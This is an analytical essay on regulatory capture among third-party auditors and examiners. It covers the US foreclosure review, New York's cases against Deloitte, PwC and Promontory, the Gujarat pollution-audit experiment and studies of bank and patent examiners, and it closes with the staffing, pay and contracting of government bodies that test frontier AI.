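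If a borrower had lost her home while the servicer was still considering her request for lower payments, the reviewer read the servicer's notes, her application, the fee and payment records, and the foreclosure lawyers' papers. A file could contain 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages. The reviewer then answered a list of mostly yes-or-no questions about state law, fees and the handling of her request. If the answers revealed a mistake, the reviewer decided whether it had cost her money and looked up the compensation in the regulators' table. A full review could take 50 hours.

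The regulators never wrote a common list of questions. One consultant's list had about 2,600 questions and another's had 16,000. Law firms interpreted state foreclosure requirements differently, and consultants disagreed about whether county rules counted. Regulators issued 29 joint pieces of guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, and some of the changes forced consultants to retrain reviewers and redo files. When the reviews stopped, regulators still had not told consultants how to compensate borrowers whose key documents were missing.

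### How two approved samples could disagree

Regulators told consultants how precise their samples should be but not what error rate to expect. Eight of the 14 plans assumed a rate of zero, even though the review existed because examiners suspected errors. With that assumption, a consultant could sample only about 100 loans in a category and look further if it found a single error. Other consultants sampled about 370, and one plan called for more work only after five errors.

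If 1% of the loans in a category contain an error, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance that a sample of 370 includes at least five is about 31%. Two borrowers with identical complaints could therefore have very different chances of compensation, depending on which consultant their servicer had hired. OCC staff told GAO that they noticed the problem only after approving the plans, though a statistician comparing the plans would probably have noticed it within a few hours.

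The regulators also had no objective way to tell when a consultant had searched enough. GAO suggested comparing the number of wronged borrowers each consultant found with an estimate from a random sample of all the servicer's loans. If the sample implied 20,000 wronged borrowers and the consultant had found 5,000, the consultant would need to keep looking. Most consultants drew such a sample, but regulators had not asked for one, and the samples were too inconsistent to compare reliably.

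### The cost and the settlement

By August 2012, the consultants had cost the servicers $1.7 billion, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). In November, the consultants estimated that finishing the reviews would cost at least $2 billion more. That would have brought the total to at least $3.7 billion, compared with the about $1.2 billion in compensation that the OCC expected the reviews to lead to.

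At the 11 original servicers that settled in January 2013, consultants had completed about 14% of the files due for review. The results varied widely, even among the six servicers whose consultants had made the most progress. GAO withheld their names because the work was incomplete.

| Servicer | Files completed | Completed files showing financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| K | 57.3% | 23.9% |
| H | 27.1% | 1.2% |
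| J | 26.1% | 3.3% |
| F | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| I | 22.3% | 0.6% |
| G | 9.6% | 11.4% |

Servicer K may have treated its customers far worse than servicer I did. Its consultant may also have been stricter, or have started with the worst files. Regulators could not tell, because they had not compared the consultants' questions.

Regulators began to end the reviews in January 2013, mainly because of the cost and the long wait for borrowers. By then, the orders covered 16 servicers. Fifteen eventually agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and provide $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. Fourteen of these servicers sorted borrowers into categories using facts already in their records, such as whether a borrower had been bankrupt, without deciding whether the servicer had made a mistake. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and averaged just under $900.

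GAO tested the total against other assumptions about costs and error rates and judged it generally reasonable, although the regulators had done little testing themselves. Most eligible borrowers had received their money by December 2013, whereas finishing the reviews might have taken another year or two. But a family that lost its home through a servicer's error could receive the same amount as one whose foreclosure was proper. The completed files mostly confirmed weaknesses that examiners themselves had found in 2010.

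The regulators were also lenient about the other $6 billion. Most servicers GAO interviewed expected to meet their obligation without giving borrowers more help than they already did. Regulators checked that the servicers had suitable policies for preventing foreclosures, but the OCC was not testing whether servicers followed them, and most Federal Reserve teams had not started checking.

### What three consultants left out

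The foreclosure reviews ended before anyone could establish whether the consultants had favoured the servicers that paid them. The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, found more direct evidence of such favouritism in other consultants' drafts and emails.

Its first case concerned Deloitte's work for the British bank Standard Chartered. In 2004, regulators required the bank to hire an outside firm to review its New York branch's transactions. Deloitte cut an anti-money-laundering recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected, according to International Accounting Bulletin. It also gave the bank confidential information about other clients. Investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money, according to the Washington Examiner's *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013).

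PwC's case was more serious. In 2007, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired PwC to review payments involving countries under US sanctions, so that the bank could report its own violations. Eleven months into the 12-month job, PwC learned that the bank had told employees to remove details from payment messages that would have triggered alerts. In its draft report, PwC warned regulators that it would have investigated differently if it had known this at the start. At the bank's request, PwC deleted the warning and wrote that its method had been appropriate, according to Zagaris (2016), a lawyer's account of all three cases. The final report also stated that the bank's instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data, a conclusion PwC had originally attributed to the bank, according to Business Standard.

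A PwC executive defended the report as "detailed" and said it had "disclosed the relevant facts". Posner (2014) noted that the settlement apparently identified no violation of law. According to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014), the bank later paid another $315 million for pressuring PwC. That was more than 12 times what PwC paid.

The third firm, Promontory, earned $54.5 million for reviewing Standard Chartered's dealings with sanctioned countries. Here too, the bank had reported itself. The department accused Promontory of changing reports to "soften" and "tone down" their language, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers. For example, it changed the heading "New Potential Violations" to "Highlights of Changes". It also left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing.

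Promontory accused the department of "regulatory overreach" and of taking a handful of emails out of context. It said it had reviewed about 131,000 transactions and that a two-year investigation had found no substantive errors. According to Compass Lexecon's *NY State Department of Financial Services Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (2015), an economist hired for the case argued that consultants commonly discuss their work with clients and that this can improve it. He was right that a bank should be able to correct a wrong date or a misread payment. But a report's wording can hide what its figures mean even when every figure is accurate, so the absence of substantive errors doesn't answer the department's complaint.

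| Consultant | Date of agreement | Payment | Suspension from new work | What the agreement stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | June 2013 | $10 million | One year | It broke state banking law by sharing other banks' confidential information |
| PwC | August 2014 | $25 million | Two years | It lacked the necessary objectivity, integrity and autonomy |
| Promontory | August 2015 | $15 million | Six months | Some of its actions did not meet the department's current requirements |

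The suspensions covered only certain regulatory work, and Promontory could continue its existing projects during its suspension. Promontory admitted no wrongdoing and paid about 28% of what it had earned from the project.

The Deloitte agreement included a code of conduct that the department intended to apply to other consultants. The code required a consultant to disclose its work for the bank over the previous three years, report any serious disagreement with the bank and keep a record of recommendations the bank did not follow. The department would meet the consultant at least once a month. PwC accepted similar terms. The 2015 settlement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, also requires Promontory to document every change it makes to a report at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyer.

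The department does not license consultants, but it controls who may see confidential information about the banks it supervises. Consultants can do little regulatory work without that access, so the department had considerable leverage over them. Promontory's lawyer questioned the department's own independence, arguing that action against Promontory would benefit the department's former head, Benjamin Lawsky, who had left to start a consulting firm.

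A record of changes is a simple safeguard, because an official can see that a warning has been removed without knowing how to analyse 131,000 payments. It works less well if the consultant knows what the client wants and never writes the warning down.

### Skilled person reviews in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, can order a report by an outside expert on a firm it is concerned about. In law, the expert is called a "skilled person". The FCA says it always sets the scope and the firm always pays, but either can appoint the expert.

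The firm can choose the reviewer, subject to the FCA's approval, much as in the foreclosure review. The FCA can also appoint the reviewer and contract with it directly, as the Connecticut Insurance Department can when it outsources an examination at the insurer's expense.

The FCA reported commissioning 30 reviews in the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, with nine in the first quarter, six in the second, 11 in the third and four in the fourth. Eleven of the 30 reviews concerned financial crime and one concerned technology and information management. The published categories do not show whether any of the reviews covered AI.

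The FCA appointed the reviewer itself in only five of the 30 cases. In the other 25, the firm had a say in who would investigate it. The FCA's power to appoint may influence those cases too, since a firm that proposes a friendly reviewer risks losing its say.

Three reviews of insurers and insurance intermediaries completed in 2025/26 cost £624,784, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The review contracted by the FCA cost £257,940, and the two contracted by firms averaged about £183,000. Three reviews are too few to show that direct appointment costs more, but they indicate roughly what a focused investigation costs. The American foreclosure review was a search for individual victims among millions of loans, which is bound to cost far more than a report on one firm's controls.

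### Loyalty to the client and supervision by the regulator

The New York cases mainly concern loyalty. The consultants had the skill to find the problems, and in some cases had already described them in drafts, but they changed their reports to suit the client. More regulatory staff might have caught the consultants sooner, but would not have removed their reason for changing the reports.

The foreclosure review failed mainly because of poor supervision. Even honest consultants would have reached inconsistent results, because they used different questions, samples and readings of the law. GAO blamed poor planning and monitoring more than a lack of staff, but shortages played some part. Examiners at one of the larger servicers, for example, had no time to help check other reviews.

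Weak supervision can also protect a bad consultant. Brown told the Senate Banking Committee that one of the seven firms in the foreclosure review had received more than one formal notice to improve its work and had still not improved it by the time of the settlement. The OCC refused to name the firm, citing the confidentiality of supervisory information. Confidentiality helps examiners get candid answers from banks, but here it also kept potential clients from learning which consultant to avoid.

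Both problems would probably recur if regulators ordered AI audits this way. Suppose a regulator orders a bank to hire a consultant to find out whether its credit model treats two groups unfairly. A consultant who wants more work from the bank can choose the measure that makes the gap look smallest. If the consultant does this before drafting the report, the record of changes won't reveal it. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the measure before the consultant sees the data, and by requiring the consultant to send the first results to the bank and the regulator at the same time. Appointing the consultant directly would also help, though a firm that depends on banks for most of its income will still not want a reputation for being harsh.

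Supervising the consultant is harder than changing who hires it, which a regulator can do by rewriting a contract. Supervision requires someone at the regulator with enough statistical expertise to know which measure to choose.

One AI audit that arose from a legal case had a clear measure from the start. In 2022, the US Justice Department settled a lawsuit alleging that Facebook's algorithms discriminated when choosing who saw housing advertisements. Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to build a system to make the audience that saw each advertisement more closely match the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. In January 2023, the two sides set numerical targets, and they jointly selected the consulting firm Guidehouse to verify the results. Agreeing on a measure was easier for one company's system than it would be for 14 banks with different models and records.

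AI audits would have a practical advantage over the foreclosure review when the decisions are in a database, because the regulator can give every consultant the same test program and rerun it itself. In many cases someone will still have to read a file, such as when an insurer denied a claim after a model summarised the medical notes. Consultants could use language models to read those files more cheaply, but the regulator would then have to check the consultant's AI as well as the insurer's.

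A regulator could discover many of these inconsistencies early by giving every consultant the same few files. In the foreclosure review, 14 teams could each have reviewed the same 20 loans. At 50 hours a file, this would have taken 14,000 hours. Even at $1,500 an hour, the highest rate for consultants that Brown had seen reported, it would have cost $21 million, or about 1.2% of what the consultants had cost by August 2012. If half the teams had found an error in a file and the others had not, the regulators could have settled the question before anyone opened the remaining 800,000 files.

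## What studies have measured about capture

PwC's deleted warning shows that a paying client can get a consultant to soften a report, but not how often this happens or whether a different contract would have prevented it. Economists have studied both questions among pollution auditors in India, and have looked for favouritism by American bank and patent examiners. The evidence on examiners stationed inside large banks is weaker and comes mostly from interviews and one examiner's secret recordings.

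### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state pollution regulator. Audit teams have to renew their certification every two years, and a firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who file false reports can lose their certification. But the plant chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

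The regulator barely reviewed the audit reports because it considered them unreliable, and industry went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not act on them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. Auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

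Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
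| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced visits to re-check 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay, from the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of the study, the researchers re-checked some plants that were audited under the ordinary rules, without warning the auditors.

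Under the ordinary rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the pollution limit, and many of these readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, the share was about 6%. Auditors at plants under the ordinary rules reported pollution that was too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The new rules reduced this error by 50% to 70%.

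Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. This is probably the most useful result for regulators, because it suggests they can get better reports from the auditors they already have.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had reduced it most. Those plants had the most to fear from a truthful report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had not punished anyone.

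Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because plants under the new rules got all of them together. To test every combination of random assignment, pooled payment, re-checks and accuracy pay, they would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants each. They found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. An auditor can pocket a higher fee if nobody checks the work, and auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency as long as plants choose them. An auditor assigned at random will still be tempted to skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

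The experiment has other limits. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether plants would accept a levy to fund it. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system. Pollution is easier to re-check than most properties of an AI system, because a second person can take the same reading with the same instrument, whereas the result of a fairness test depends on the measure chosen.

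### Bank examiners from two governments

State-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the 1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. This schedule is useful to researchers because a bank cannot choose the more lenient supervisor in a bad year.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used it to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. The ratings cover capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The main sample consisted of banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better on a five-point scale where 1 is best, between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

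Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often. The difference was largest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Judging a bank's controls over its AI requires similar discretion, so two competent examiners could easily disagree about them.

Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision, probably because federal examiners made them correct problems. Some banks began adjusting their accounts before the federal team arrived. This would have made the two sets of ratings more alike, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

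Bank outcomes suggest that the federal ratings were more accurate, not just tougher. More banks failed in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, and a bank with a larger gap between its two ratings was more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues thought it unlikely that the system was an efficient division of labour, with a quick state check followed by a thorough federal one, because state examiners were reversing federal downgrades. The gap between ratings also widened when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination.

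In an early draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences in leniency between states. By April 2013, they had concluded that state examiners were lenient to protect the local economy. Of the factors they tested, local unemployment had the largest effect. State examiners were also more lenient where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as an explanation.

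These conclusions about causes are less certain than the finding about ratings, because the schedule determined which supervisor examined a bank, but nothing similar determined which states had high unemployment or small budgets. Comparisons between states could also miss an individual examiner who favours one bank in the hope of working there.

Still, the result about staff and money matters for AI. An insurance department that accepts a weak validation report may look captured when it has nobody who can spot the report's flaws. Such a department would benefit from hiring a statistician but not from stricter ethics rules.

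### Examiners who leave for industry

The best evidence that examiners favour future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and law firms handle most applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience typically earns $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. Law firms advertise the former examiners on their staff.

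In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. According to a summary by the law firm Boult, *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, the study covered over 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left for law firms. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners could not simply choose easy cases from firms they liked.

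In a 2024 revision of the paper, the researchers report that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally granted 60 of every 100 applications would have granted about 68 to 71 of those from a future employer. Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, possibly because they hoped to work for those firms too.

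Three findings suggest that examiners were favouring prospective employers, rather than just joining the firms whose work they most respected. The favouritism was strongest in years when private employers were hiring, which should not affect an examiner's respect for a firm. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find their next job, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. And the patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents than other patents did, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

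Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, which found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hired its tougher lawyers. They also cite Kempf, who found that some analysts at credit rating agencies gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but that these analysts were more accurate overall. A 2025 review of this research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, concludes that the revolving door's effects can differ between agencies.

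Some of these findings are compatible, because an examiner can be strict in general and lenient towards one firm. Suppose an examiner inspects ten banks and finds ten problems at each, except at the bank she hopes to join, where she finds five. She averages 9.5 problems per bank. A colleague who finds eight at every bank has no favourites but looks more lenient on average. Patent records let the researchers compare how the same examiner treated different firms, which would have revealed this kind of favouritism.

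The employer's needs matter too. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains from hiring someone who built strong cases there. A bank that wants to improve its model validation might hire the examiner who found the most faults, while a vendor that wants quick approval might prefer someone more lenient. A regulator's AI specialists could expect offers from both kinds of employer.

The patent office may also be unusually vulnerable to favouritism. Supervisors formally approve junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Bank examiners usually work in teams, but an insurance department with a single expert on predictive models is more like the patent office, since nobody else there can judge whether the expert has been too generous.

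### Examiners stationed inside large banks

Large banks have examiners who work in their offices for years. These resident examiners can learn how a bank operates and notice problems early, but they also see its staff every day and need their cooperation.

In 2009, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Columbia Business School professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not foreseen the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight senior staff and interviewed dozens of employees. He found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses and deferred too much to banks, which made them less forceful in finding and pursuing problems. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to ProPublica, senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused.

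In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) described two kinds of regulatory capture to the Senate. In strong capture, a regulator gives companies benefits they want, such as protection from competition. In weak capture, it fails to enforce rules that companies dislike. He had found a great deal of weak capture at the New York Fed, but no evidence that it put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

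Beim relied on interviews, had no comparison group and did not count the findings that examiners had dropped. The New York Fed paid for the study and expected it to stay confidential, so employees had little reason to exaggerate the problem for the public. But Beim could not show how much of their deference came from hopes of a job, fear of their bosses or the need for information.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in October 2011 and stationed at Goldman Sachs, recorded about 46 hours of meetings that show how pressure inside an agency can weaken a finding. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on the recordings in 2014. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her boss, Michael Silva, who had helped Beim with his study, pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct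 and pressed her to change her conclusion. Segarra offered to submit her original conclusion and let senior officials overrule her. The New York Fed dismissed her a week later, after seven months in the job, and Silva told her that it had lost confidence in her.

The New York Fed says it fired Segarra purely because of her performance, and Goldman says she was wrong about the policy. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code would not count as the firm-wide policy described in the guidance. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without deciding who was right, saying the facts did not fit the law she had sued under.

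The recordings cover one team at one bank, and Segarra chose what to record. They also suggest motives for leniency other than a future job. Silva considered a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the New York Fed's general counsel warned him against asserting powers the Fed did not have. Another examiner worried that pressing Goldman too hard would discourage it from volunteering information, even though banks must answer the Fed's questions. Goldman noted that Segarra had interviewed for jobs there three times without success, but if she still wanted to work there, it did not make her lenient.

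Whoever was right about the policy, an agency should keep an examiner's original conclusion on file and record the reason if her superiors change it. New York's bank regulator required something similar of Promontory after its reports on Standard Chartered. When an agency examines AI, a specialist may be the only person involved who understands a test result, and a manager who wants consensus can easily remove it from the report.

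### What the Federal Reserve changed

At a November 2014 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015), Dudley described the Fed's reforms. He said that a committee from across the Federal Reserve System now made the important decisions about the largest banks, and that only three of its 16 members came from New York. Examiners compared several banks at once, spent more time at headquarters and moved to another institution after three to five years. In annual performance reviews, managers also considered willingness to speak up.

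Comparing banks seems the most promising of these changes for AI. An examiner who sees only one bank's credit model may accept its managers' explanation for a missing test, but one who has seen five similar models will know whether the other banks ran it. Moving decisions to a committee protects against one compromised official, but it also adds another stage at which people can weaken a finding.

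The senators were sceptical. The day before, they had learned that a former New York Fed examiner at Goldman had received confidential information from a former colleague. Dudley defended the handling of the Santander deal, saying that Fed lawyers had judged it legal and that the Spanish regulator had not objected. He argued that the Fed's record should be judged by how much stronger the banks had become financially since the crisis. Higher capital requirements could have produced much of that improvement even if examiners remained deferential.

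Three years later, GAO examined the new system by reviewing documents and interviewing examiners, some in focus groups. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) describes weaknesses in how the Fed monitored its own safeguards. The Fed had policies on the revolving door but did not systematically collect data on where its examiners had worked before and where they went afterwards, so it could not run even a basic version of the patent study on its own staff.

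Such a study would be harder now. In 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC raised the threshold for formal findings, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. If examiners issue fewer findings, researchers will struggle to tell how much of the drop comes from the new policy and how much from deference to banks.

### Matching remedies to causes

The usual remedies for capture address different influences, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

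| Remedy | Influence it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Firms choose auditors with a reputation for leniency | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Pooled payment | Firms can reward a favourable report | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Re-checks | Auditors can invent or soften results unnoticed | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Rotation | Examiners become loyal to people they see every day | Weak |
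| Cooling-off periods | Examiners hope to work for firms they inspect | Favouritism is well documented at the patent office, but researchers did not test a ban |

State insurance departments choose their contract examiners, but insurers pay them. The Gujarat experiment cannot show whether changing only who chooses the examiners is enough. A department could get closer to the experimental system by charging all insurers a levy, paying examiners from it at a fixed rate, and having a second specialist repeat some of their tests.

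The second specialist would not need to re-check many of the auditor's results. If an auditor falsifies ten results and the regulator re-checks 20% of all results at random, the chance of re-checking at least one falsified result is about 89%. But the re-check has to be good enough to reveal the fault. A reviewer who only rereads the report would miss invented data.

None of these studies concerned AI audits. Recent research on AI is related but does not measure the same thing. Gerchick and colleagues studied New York City's bias audits but could not establish whether the auditors were lenient. Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors could catch a cheating developer, but not whether an auditor's pay affected the report.

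New York could run a version of the Gujarat experiment on its bias audits. The city would assign and pay the auditors for half the employers, let the other half choose their own, and have independent statisticians repeat every audit using the employers' original records. If the new rules cut false passes from 29% to 6%, the same drop as for false readings in Gujarat, about 39 audits in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 published audits, so a large enough sample may exist, though detecting a smaller effect would require many more audits.

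Rotation is more popular than the evidence justifies. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant, but auditors still filed false readings, probably because their next client also wanted a favourable report. Europe requires notified bodies to change a company's lead auditor after three years, but this rule has a similar weakness because the company can keep the same certifier. Rotation makes more sense for government examiners, whose salaries do not depend on the bank, but the agency loses some of what they have learned about the bank's models each time they move.

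The study of state and federal bank examiners compared agencies that took turns, not individual examiners who rotated, so it does not show that rotation works either. Before the 1990s reform, both agencies examined a bank in each period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient when the agencies began to alternate, which suggests that a second supervisor helps most when the tougher one is involved in every period.

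Cooling-off periods directly restrict the industry jobs that examiners can take after leaving an agency. Certain senior examiners are banned for one year from joining banks they supervised, and Beim proposed in his testimony to extend the ban to three years and to the whole industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their findings do not by themselves justify such restrictions, because a ban could discourage talented people from joining an agency and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Both objections are especially serious for AI specialists, who have many other options and whose skills can become outdated in much less than three years.

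A regulator can instead re-check the recent work of anyone who leaves for a firm they examined. This lets people change jobs but gives them a reason to be careful before they leave. GAO's *Bank Supervision* reports that the FDIC has a process for reviewing departing bank examiners' files but had not fully implemented it at the time of GAO's review. For AI, the reviewer would need to rerun some of the examiner's tests, which is impossible if only the departed examiner knew how.

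Re-checks can reveal that an examiner was wrong, but neither they nor the other remedies give the agency its own understanding of a new technology. In about 1980, Beim was selling swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, at a bank the New York Fed supervised. Fed officials asked him to explain swaps, and he spent several hours doing so, but they still understood the contracts much less well than the bankers who worked with them full time. Beim recommended hiring bright, independent-minded people and training them extensively, which would also address the shortage of skilled staff that Agarwal and colleagues linked to lenient state supervision.

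## Government bodies that test frontier AI

Britain has done for frontier AI roughly what Beim recommended for bank supervision. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside the science ministry. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, but it cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. The European Union's AI Office can do both, though it pays its specialists much less.

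### Four bodies and their powers

Developers work with AISI voluntarily. AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them, but the most capable models are usually closed. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If developers stopped cooperating, AISI would be testing models several months behind the frontier.

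The American equivalent also depends on cooperation. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in its early years it mostly tested models in partnership with companies, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI has tested several models jointly with AISI, most recently Kimi K3, which they found was behind the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal regulators, but none of the proposals has become law.

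The EU AI Office has the broadest legal powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a live connection or its source code, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the office when a model in training is about to cross the threshold for "systemic risk". Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also send the office a report on each such model's tests and safeguards.

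The office has few people to read those reports. In late 2025 it had 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. They worked in six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models mainly for the risks of autonomous action, has 30 staff working on that alone. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall.

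New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the office cannot enforce anything before then. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will assess developers and publish a yearly report, but the act gives it no general right to run their models.

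| Body | Technical staff | Budget | Power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | None | By agreement, sometimes before release |
| US CAISI | No official count | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | None | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | 125 in late 2025, including non-technical staff | No separate figure | Can investigate, restrict models and impose fines | Can demand it |
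| New York office | Not published | Not published | Disclosure rules from January 2027 | Mainly documents |

The British and American budget figures are probably out of date, but they suggest how differently the two governments began.

The Department of Financial Services is a reasonable choice to administer a law based on disclosure. It caught PwC and Promontory softening their reports, so it knows how to look for what a document leaves out. But bank and insurance examiners have little experience judging whether a developer tested a model hard enough. If the new office hires people who can judge this, they could also help their colleagues examine insurers' claims models, which would be an advantage over putting the office in a department of its own.

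### Pay, hiring and people who leave

*Regulating AI Agents* compares base pay for senior technical jobs.

| Employer | Base pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The jobs are not identical. EU officials pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, so the difference in take-home pay is somewhat smaller than it looks. But the figures leave out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary. A specialist who took a mid-range job at AISI instead of one at an AI company would give up about $540,000 over three years, before counting shares.

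AISI can pay more than most of the civil service because it adds a technical allowance to the ordinary salary. Since 2023, an exemption has let American agencies hire AI specialists without the usual competitive ranking. This speeds up hiring but does not raise the pay cap, which was $195,200 for most federal employees in 2025. The AI Office must follow the European Commission's general employment rules. Slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities have delayed appointments there, including some to leadership posts.

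Governments can also borrow staff through secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for an agency while keeping a job elsewhere, often with the home employer still paying the salary. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits this way, and the Commission borrows officials from national governments. Secondments work well for building a particular test, but less well for maintaining it after the person who understands it has left. Staff from AI companies would bring more current knowledge, but they might then help judge their own employer or its competitors.

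People move both ways between governments and AI developers. AISI recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford in its first months, and Elizabeth Kelly, who ran CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither fact is evidence of favouritism. A study like the one of patent examiners would be hard to do because there are few major developers and relatively few tests.

### Contractors for the EU AI Office

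An agency that cannot hire enough specialists can contract the work out. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to help it test general-purpose models. Four covered the main dangers identified in the code of practice: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and manipulation. The fifth covered wider harms to society, and the sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents. It is less clear who does the work under each contract and which other clients they have.

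Those other clients matter because few organisations can do this work, and many of them already work with developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as the company's evaluators. If a contractor wrote biological tests for the AI Office while advising a developer, its staff might mention, without any corrupt intent, what kind of question the tests include. The developer could then train its model to do well on them.

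EU procurement rules let the Commission reject bidders with conflicting professional interests. The AI Act is stricter about outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a particular model, requiring them to be independent of every AI provider. But a contractor that only designs tests may not count as such an expert. The AI Office could close this gap by publishing the names of each contractor's AI clients and having its own staff write some test questions that no contractor would see.

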